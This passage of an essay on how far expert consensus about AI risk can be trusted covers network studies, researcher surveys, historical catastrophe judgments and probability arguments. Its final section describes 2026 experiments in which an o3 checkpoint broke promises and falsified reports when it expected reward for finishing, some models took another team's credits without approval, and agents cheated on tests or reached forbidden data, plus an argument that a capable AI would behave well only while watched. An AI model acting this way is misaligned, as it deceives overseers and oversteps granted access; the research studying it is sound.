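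These links show that opinions could spread easily, but not that they did. The article reports that many prominent researchers credit the writings of one man, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with their decision to enter the field, which is its most relevant detail for double counting.

The article also shows open disagreement. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour) "misguided" and blames the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers for it. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its own work in this area, so a popular line of research can lose support. *A genealogy of AI safety* makes the role of funders less clear, since it finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, far less than would be expected from the field's attention to it. It also finds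 that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller conducted the largest network study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They separate "safety" research, on topics such as deceptive AI and existential risk, from "ethics" research, on present harms such as biased decisions.

1. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025.
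2. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. They labelled a paper "pure safety" if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if all came from the other list, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled authors in the same way, from all their papers.
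4. They dropped authors with only one paper and linked the remaining 4,564 to their co-authors.

They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, compared with 73.5% of those involving a safety researcher and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher.

These three percentages are exactly consistent if the only links counted are safety–safety, ethics–ethics and safety–ethics. In that case, there are about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the camps, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1%, stay within a camp. If the same links had formed at random, about half would have stayed within a camp, so the separation is real. But "mixed" authors make up 51% of the 4,564, and the arithmetic suggests that the calculation either leaves them out or assigns them to a side. The divide looks much less sharp when they are included.

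The gap is smaller on other measures. In the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but they also lie on 53% when the labels are shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific collaborators and has little to do with the divide.

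The labels also describe topics, not beliefs. Someone who writes about making image classifiers robust could count as a safety researcher even if they consider an AI catastrophe absurd. The study also omits preprints and anything posted only on forums, where part of the community does much of its arguing.

Social science PhD students made a narrower map in 2026. They picked 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. They started from landmark papers and checked their choices against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of the authors are in a single connected network. Fewer than 10% have had more than one affiliation, but they make up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by how often they lie on the shortest paths between others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind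 publish the most papers, but elite universities are more central.

Institutions in this network were hardly more likely to work with others of their own type than with different types. The students therefore describe AI safety as a "trading zone", in which companies, universities and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy without merging into one field. This fits poorly with the picture of a sealed community. However, the students published the map to ask for corrections, and one reader objected that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole sample. Training programmes also borrow mentors from universities, which might make universities look more central than they are.

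Neither map shows how beliefs spread. A paper with 20 authors creates 190 links, even if its authors never discussed whether AI might kill everyone, and people who have never written together may have read the same essay. Suppose Ines and Jonas both fear AI and publish a paper together. They may have reached this view separately and teamed up because of it, Ines may have persuaded Jonas, or both may have read *Superintelligence* as students. The map looks the same in all three cases, but their opinions are independent only in the first.

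### What AI researchers have read

Surveys come closer to measuring beliefs. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at a major conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about 9% were AI safety researchers. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship that also funded the survey.

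Field found two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters are of statements, so one person can agree with some from each. In the sample, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% said both.

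Many respondents did not know the community's vocabulary. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58% were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

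Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the correlation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology, and found no significant change in their opinions.

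Some people seem to reach part of the view without reading the literature. Since 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, at least 14% were in both groups. They could have got the idea from films or the news, but probably not from the technical papers the community shares.

A larger survey suggests that few AI researchers put existential risk first. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, received 4,260 usable responses in mid-2024, at a response rate of 7.6%. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% of respondents named existential risk and 11% named malicious use. In an earlier survey that Field cites, roughly 40% of AI researchers gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The results are compatible, because someone can take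 a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities hides people's uncertainty, but their own question about a single worry doesn't record what else concerns people.

Opinions within the community vary more than the talk of groupthink suggests. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports 59 responses from people attending a meeting on existential risk in 2026. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The odds implied by the highest answer were 361 times those implied by the lowest, a slightly larger ratio than the one between the two sides' medians at the start of the adversarial collaboration. On average, respondents leaned slightly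 towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the danger in Carlsmith's argument, and wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

One commenter called the survey an echo chamber because the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, given them memos by central figures to read, and then polled them. An organizer replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

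### People who join because they are worried

Members of a community can agree without having influenced one another. Suppose 1,000 researchers each consider the case for AI risk on their own, and 100 find it convincing. If 60% of the convinced and 2% of the others take jobs in AI safety, the community has 78 members, of whom 60, or 77%, are convinced. An outsider who judges the arguments by polling this community will greatly overestimate how persuasive they are, since they convinced only 10% of the researchers who considered them.

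The usual practice of giving less weight to opinions that share a source would not correct this mistake, because these 60 people judged independently. The outsider needs to know about the other 940, most of whom never joined the group. The published surveys don't provide this information, because they sample either the community or AI researchers in general, many of whom have never studied the arguments.

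Real recruitment probably involves both selection and influence. Ahmed has met people who disagree with some of effective altruism's ideas but like its community. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises the concern that people skim the texts for a reading group and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Such people may pick up their beliefs after joining.

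The same processes can operate among sceptics. Researchers who find the arguments weak work on something else, where they mostly meet others who did the same. Ethics researchers are nearly as likely as safety researchers to collaborate within their own camp. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited to collect critical work that had struggled to find a publisher. Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. A reader who discounts papers that worried researchers review for their friends should discount these too, although being reviewed this way doesn't make them wrong.

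Separation does not always reflect disagreement. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) attributed the divide between the AI safety and AI ethics communities mainly to a lack of access to each other's people and knowledge.

### Telling a cascade from double counting

To detect a cascade, researchers would need to know what people privately thought before they heard others' views. Suppose that among the first people to speak publicly, 80% of those who privately lean towards believing the danger is real say that it is, as do 20% of those who lean the other way. The first group is then four times as likely as the second to say the danger is real. If the figures for later speakers are 90% and 85%, the ratio is only about 1.06, so a later speaker's statement that the danger is real reveals almost nothing about that person's own judgement.

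People can copy a majority view only if they can tell what it is. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, report that many people they talked to had very different ideas of where the alignment community stood on the issues in their polls. This counts against a community-wide cascade on those issues, though cascades could still occur within smaller groups.

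*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* urged readers to say whose views they were relying on and to fill in a survey on the subject. In October 2022, 91 forum users named the people they deferred to most on when advanced AI would arrive, and the most common answer was themselves. One respondent later doubted that their view had been independent, and suspected that it had come largely from being around people who deferred to the same few forecasters. *Broad timelines* gives probabilities close to its author's personal view to try to avoid "deference cascades", but its author finds it hard to separate that view from what other people have said.

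Detecting double counting requires a different record, one that traces each claim a person has heard back to its origin. Experimental results need the same tracing, because a reader may see an unreplicated result in twenty later papers and still have evidence from only one experiment. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations.

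Training programmes could collect the most useful data on selection and influence. MATS receives about twenty times as many applications as it did three years ago and rejects most of them. It could ask every applicant how likely they think an existential catastrophe is, and ask again a year later. If applicants were already much more worried than other machine learning students, that would point to selection. If those who narrowly got in then became more worried than those who narrowly missed out, the difference would measure the community's influence.

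## Past judgments of catastrophes that could not be tried

The table compares three cases in which groups of scientists judged a danger that is now much better understood. Researchers could run trials in the first case, as the bandit model assumes, but not in the other two.

| | Stomach ulcers | Ignition of the atmosphere | Particle colliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged? | Doctors and medical researchers in many countries | A few physicists on the American atomic bomb project | Particle physicists, some employed by the laboratories concerned |
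| How connected were they? | Loosely, mostly through journals | Very closely, and in secret | Closely, but they published their arguments |
| What evidence did they have? | Tissue samples and the results of treatment | Nuclear theory and a few measurements | Theory, and similar collisions in nature |
| Could they run trials first? | Yes, one patient at a time | No | No |
| What settled the question? | Bacteria in patients, and cures with antibiotics | A calculation, then the explosion itself | Calculations, then years of safe operation |

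### Stomach ulcers

From the late nineteenth century, some researchers blamed stomach ulcers on bacteria and others blamed acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people and reported finding no bacteria living in their stomachs. On the usual account, this study led researchers to drop the bacterial hypothesis for decades. Robin Warren saw spiral bacteria in a human stomach in 1979, and in the 1980s he and Barry Marshall argued that these bacteria caused ulcers. Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

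Zollman chose this case in 2010 because it resembles the doctors' problem. Researchers could try treatments repeatedly, but those who thought bacteria irrelevant had little reason to look for them.

*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) has since cast doubt on this account. It reports a search of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four named bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Most researchers had apparently lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published anything. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons were successfully treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and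 a wave of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War made stress look like a cause. Many researchers also thought that several causes worked together, so they did not face a choice between two options.

Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case does not show harm from too much communication, and they doubt that historians will easily find one that does. But their search covers only one decade and one language. The earlier failures to reproduce results might have discouraged researchers, much as a run of bad luck discourages the doctors in the model, but nobody has shown that this happened.

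Palmer's mistake also differs from the doctors' bad luck. Palmer used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly, although an earlier study that Palmer cited had stressed the need for a silver stain. Suppose a reader in 1954 thought there was a 5% chance that the method could not detect the bacteria at all. If half of all stomachs contained them, a working method would almost certainly have found some, so the probability of finding none was about 5%. If no stomachs contained them, it was 100%. The result should therefore have divided the reader's odds in favour of bacteria by about 20. Ten patients would have produced nearly all of this effect, and the other 1,170 added almost nothing because they were tested with the same possibly flawed method.

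The trials that doctors did run partly supported the wrong theory. According to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, acid-reducing treatments healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. The ulcers tended to return when treatment stopped, so a doctor who counted healed ulcers after a few weeks would have drawn a different conclusion from one who counted permanent cures.

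More communication might have helped ulcer research. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but could not get the results published and eventually had to pay a fine. In Zollman's model, by contrast, a scientist's neighbours always learn of such results.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight of them, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. That summer Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than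 to take that chance. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him calling it "the ultimate catastrophe".

The physicists could not use a small explosion to test whether the atmosphere would catch fire, so they had to calculate. In a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be impossible. Bethe and Teller checked the result before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report.

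A fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot electrons cause the main loss by giving off radiation, which escapes because air is so transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch, and that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most any likely reaction could supply. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature far higher than the bombs then under consideration could produce over a large enough volume. Another effect, in which electrons pass energy to light, would widen the margin as the heated region grew.

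"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a fusion reaction to spread through the atmosphere. But it added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable".

Some doubt, or at least nervousness, remained. Hours before Trinity, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw the unexpectedly long flash and briefly wondered whether the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe later told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported.

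This small, closely linked group reached the right answer about the bombs later built. Its members could not lock in as the doctors do, because their calculations did not depend on which answer they favoured, and a colleague who doubted a step could redo it. But because they worked in secret, no outsider could have pointed out a reaction they had all overlooked.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, bomb designers did overlook a reaction. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear device from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers expected the lithium-6 in the fuel to take part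 in the reaction, but it made up only 40% of the lithium. They had not realized how much energy the rest, lithium-7, would contribute.

Bravo's yield was roughly two and a half times the prediction. An error that large would have exceeded the narrowest margin in the ignition report. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Bravo prediction was a best estimate and the ignition margin came from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Still, the case shows that expert nuclear physicists could leave out an important process even when the stakes were high and they were trying to get the answer right.

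The yield was also less of a surprise than the usual story suggests. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, found that the designers had calculated an upper limit of 15 megatons at the request of the scientists running the test. The scientists received this figure by telegram less than two weeks before the test. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, based safety distances for personnel on an even higher limit, which may have prevented immediate deaths.

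A different error did more to harm the islanders. An earlier test, in 1952, had left puzzlingly little radioactive material on the ground, which encouraged planners to think they did not need to evacuate nearby atolls. Fallout from Bravo then exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton explosion later in the series produced a cloud of similar height and width.

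So a trial without an obvious disaster had made the planners less careful about a bigger trial. The physicists could correct their models after Bravo, but a mistake about igniting the atmosphere would have left nobody to correct it. Ordinary guarantees of learning do not apply to irreversible choices of this kind.

### Particle colliders and flawed arguments

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened at CERN near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth. They worried that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They also worried that it might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space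 that would spread at the speed of light.

Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived. One analysis put the risk of a dangerous strangelet at RHIC below 2 in a billion per year.

How much should such a number reassure anyone? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that it is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

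P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. In their example, a careful report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

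A smaller number in the report would hardly lower the reader's estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the LHC, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If the report had given that figure instead of one in a billion, the reader's estimate would still be about one in a million.

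Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that one in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. One estimate suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. The strangelet analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error in each would add up to about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

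The probability of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the safety argument is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues could find no good argument for so low a figure. A physicist might answer that most flaws in a safety argument, such as a wrong estimate of a magnetic field's strength, would not make the creation of strangelets any more likely, and the formula cannot settle this disagreement.

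Several arguments for safety are more reliable than one if they are unlikely to fail together. The LHC analysis gave three: that black holes would quickly evaporate, that any that did not would keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or Moon, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain dense stars. If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is also a 0.1% chance of a mistake common to all three, that chance rises to about one in a thousand. The structure of a community matters because people with the same training may miss the same mistake. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that it is real, and that the two then criticize each other's work.

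### When the argument is for danger

The same formula applies to an argument that a danger is real. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises an extremely low estimate and lowers an extremely high one. Suppose one argument about AI implies a 50% risk of catastrophe and another implies 0.1%, and a reader gives each a 20% chance of being flawed. The table shows the reader's estimate under each argument for different assumptions about the risk if that argument is flawed.

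| | Risk of 5% if the argument fails | Risk of 0.1% if the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for a 50% risk | 41% | 40% |
| Argument for a 0.1% risk | 1.1% | 0.1% |

A modest doubt changes the high estimate by about a fifth, but it can multiply the low one by eleven or leave it unchanged, depending on the fallback figure. Much of the dispute therefore shifts to what people should believe about AI when they set a particular argument aside, and on that question the sceptics and the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration started from very different worldviews. People's stated probabilities may also already allow for flawed reasoning, in which case applying the formula to them would count the same doubt twice.

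A common objection is that this sort of reasoning would have people act on any sufficiently terrible story, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk in public life, replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, and adds that risk managers often have to rely on rough expert judgements. Someone who is 99% sure that the argument for a 50% risk is flawed, and who otherwise sees no risk, should still put the risk at 0.5%. But the reply works only if the argument deserves even a 1% chance of being sound. The fact that someone claims a probability is not evidence that it is accurate, and a critic who finds a clear error in the argument may reasonably give it much less than 1%.

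### What survivors can observe

If the atmosphere had caught fire, no one would have survived to record it. People can look back only on choices that did not kill everyone, which may seem a reason to discount the whole record. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival does not by itself show that cosmic disasters are rare, because observers can only live in places that have escaped them.

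They looked for evidence that avoids this problem. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before the decay reached them. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They put the annual risk from colliders below one in a trillion, because nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as colliders do. Ord and colleagues treat this as correcting a real flaw, which physicists had missed for RHIC's first five years of operation.

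Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was nothing to correct. In a hypothetical case, the inhabitants of 1,000 planets each explode a nuclear bomb. On half of the planets the air cannot ignite, and on the other half the explosion has a 50% chance of igniting it. All 500 safe planets survive, along with about 250 of the others. Two-thirds of the surviving planets are therefore safe, compared with half at the start, so survivors who reason from these proportions should become more confident that their air cannot ignite. A Martian watching the Earth survive would draw the same conclusion, and Thomas argues that people on Earth should too, because they have essentially the same evidence. The argument relies on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own place in the world.

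Thomas's view seems more convincing for a simple record of survival, but it gives little reassurance about new technologies. Suppose a critic thinks the physicists were so careless that Trinity and the LHC each carried a 10% risk of ending the world. The chance of surviving both would still have been 81%, so survival should divide the critic's odds by only about 1.2. The much longer natural record does not help with AI either, because it includes cosmic-ray collisions but no AI systems. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology.

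### What a few cases can support

Even three randomly chosen cases would be weak evidence of how often experts misjudge catastrophes. If experts were wrong 63% of the time, they would get three independent cases all right about one time in twenty. These cases are also far from random. Philosophers made the ulcer case famous because researchers got it wrong, while the fears about the atmosphere and colliders are famous partly because the imagined disasters were extreme.

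The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of close links. The bomb physicists were few, secretive and closely connected, but they also had a well-tested theory and a question precise enough to calculate. Arguments about AI risk have no comparable equation for the gains and losses. We therefore cannot infer from Trinity or Castle Bravo whether fears about AI are exaggerated or reassurances about it are wrong.

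A fairer comparison would start from warnings that people recorded before the outcome and include smaller disasters, which leave survivors whether or not the warning was right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses one such warning. In 1986, engineers objected to launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, though they had no large statistical trials to support their objections. NASA launched it anyway, and all seven people on board died.

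## Tests on present AI systems as indirect evidence

Nobody can cause a small AI catastrophe to learn whether a large one would follow, just as nobody could ignite a little of the atmosphere to learn whether the rest would burn. But researchers can run thousands of experiments on today's AI systems and see the results quickly, so there is some feedback on AI risk. Three experiments from 2026 test different premises of the argument for AI risk.

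### Pleasing the grader

Carlsmith claims that AI agents with the right goals will be much harder to make than agents that merely look attractive to deploy. Reinforcement learning may be one reason. An automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from what the model does which of these it has learned.

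*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

1. They generated a large set of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty.
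2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 runs, according to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

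| Version of the model | Expects a reward for finishing | Expects a reward for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often after reading the first set of documents as it had before reading any. After reading the second set, which led it to expect the grader to reward honesty, it nearly always kept its promise. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed.

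This supports Carlsmith's premise, because such a model would pass an honesty test but might still lie when it expected no one to grade it. However, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Pleasing a grader is also different from seeking power. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect some further aim. Only the second kind closely resembles the system people fear, which would behave well until it was strong enough to stop behaving well.

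### Taking a useful shortcut

The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that AI agents will acquire resources and resist shutdown because both help with almost any goal. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether models take such steps when the steps are useful. They gave ten models seven simulated office jobs. In one job, a team's cloud-computing budget is about to run out, and the model can either ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each job came in eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

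The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In the basic version, where the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When that route was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling the models that the stakes were critical made no difference. In versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the job and in 1 of 210 if it did not.

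So usefulness affects what these models do, as the thesis predicts. But the models usually tried the official route first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. Thorstad's objection also still applies, since an agent that takes 500 credits from another department to finish a job would not necessarily be willing to disempower humanity to finish it. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a similar test of seven models, an AI judge flagged power-seeking in only 1.82% of 2,800 system administration tasks. Outside such experiments, AI companies and evaluators reported in 2026 that AI agents had cheated on tests and gained access to data they were not supposed to see.

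### Consistent aims or random mistakes

An AI system would have to pursue the wrong goal fairly consistently to take power and keep it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in this consistent way. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. The first model is more like an agent with the wrong goal, and the second is what the researchers call a hot mess.

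When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and sometimes less, on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

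This is weak evidence against the argument for AI risk. A model that gives scattered answers to hard science questions may still have a stable aim, just as a chess player who blunders at random still wants to win. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers saw no serious flaw in what developers had trained the models to do. The researchers worry that such a flaw, where it exists, will come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. The late version of o3, which lied when it expected a reward for lying, may be an example.

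### Do the results carry over?

None of the models in these experiments could have overpowered humanity. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that tests on such systems reveal little about the first system that could, because it will have an option that no earlier system had. They compare this to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would be a safe dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still stop him, so his good conduct there doesn't show what he would do with an army.

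Researchers could try to convince a weaker AI that it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI fooled this way differs from one that has a real chance and understands that it does. Studying a model's internal workings does not solve the problem either, because people would need a theory of how those workings change as systems become more capable, and they could not fully test it in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right on the first try, but only when those engineers understand very well what they are building.

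In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system will have to prove itself in less important settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions, so they expect problems to come to light in time. For example, a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and people would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it, and some safeguards don't depend on the system being trustworthy.

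Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the robot is an easy case. It fails early because it doesn't understand what people will tolerate, whereas the system they fear does understand and passes every test in which people could still switch it off. The o3 experiment makes such a system less hypothetical, because a model that is honest only when it expects a reward for honesty would do well in exactly the trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

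Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that there should be many systems that hide their aims badly before anyone builds one that does so perfectly. Developers have already noticed some deception in leading models, and Højmark and colleagues detected reward-seeking in a model that was in no position to take over. Bob could also move from the town to a province, and people could watch him at each step.

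This answer works only if the steps come slowly enough for people to learn from them, and even gradual progress can be too fast for that. A reviewer in Lawfare says the book leaves several questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious. Many doctors consult ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve a tool, and AI companies can use their newest models in their own research straight away.

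In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people can misuse AI before organizations adopt it, and that the transition will not be smooth by default. A dangerous system inside an AI company might also cause harm before organizations adopt it. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, likewise advises policymakers to react nimbly instead of relying on prediction. This is good advice for harms that people can recover from.

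Some people take a position in between. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of advanced AI, thinks that three years of work on near-human systems before they became clearly superhuman would make a takeover about three times less likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also limits what worried people can conclude from experiments. If good behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence of safety, bad behaviour in those systems may also be poor evidence of danger. Someone can give bad behaviour much more weight than good behaviour without contradiction only if they expect bad behaviour to be rare whether or not the danger is real.

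### The most that a proxy test can show

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. Those measurements were of the asteroid itself, whereas experiments on current models measure the risk of catastrophic misalignment only indirectly, which limits what they can show.

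Let L be the later danger and C a trait of current models, such as seeking a grader's approval. Suppose C has a probability of 0.8 if L is true and 0.5 if it is not, and that tests bear on L only through C. Even proof that current models have C would multiply the odds of L by only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, while proof that they lack it would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The table applies these multipliers to the final medians of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration.

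| | Before the test | If models have C | If models lack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.12% | 0.19% | 0.05% |
| Median concerned participant | 20% | 29% | 9% |

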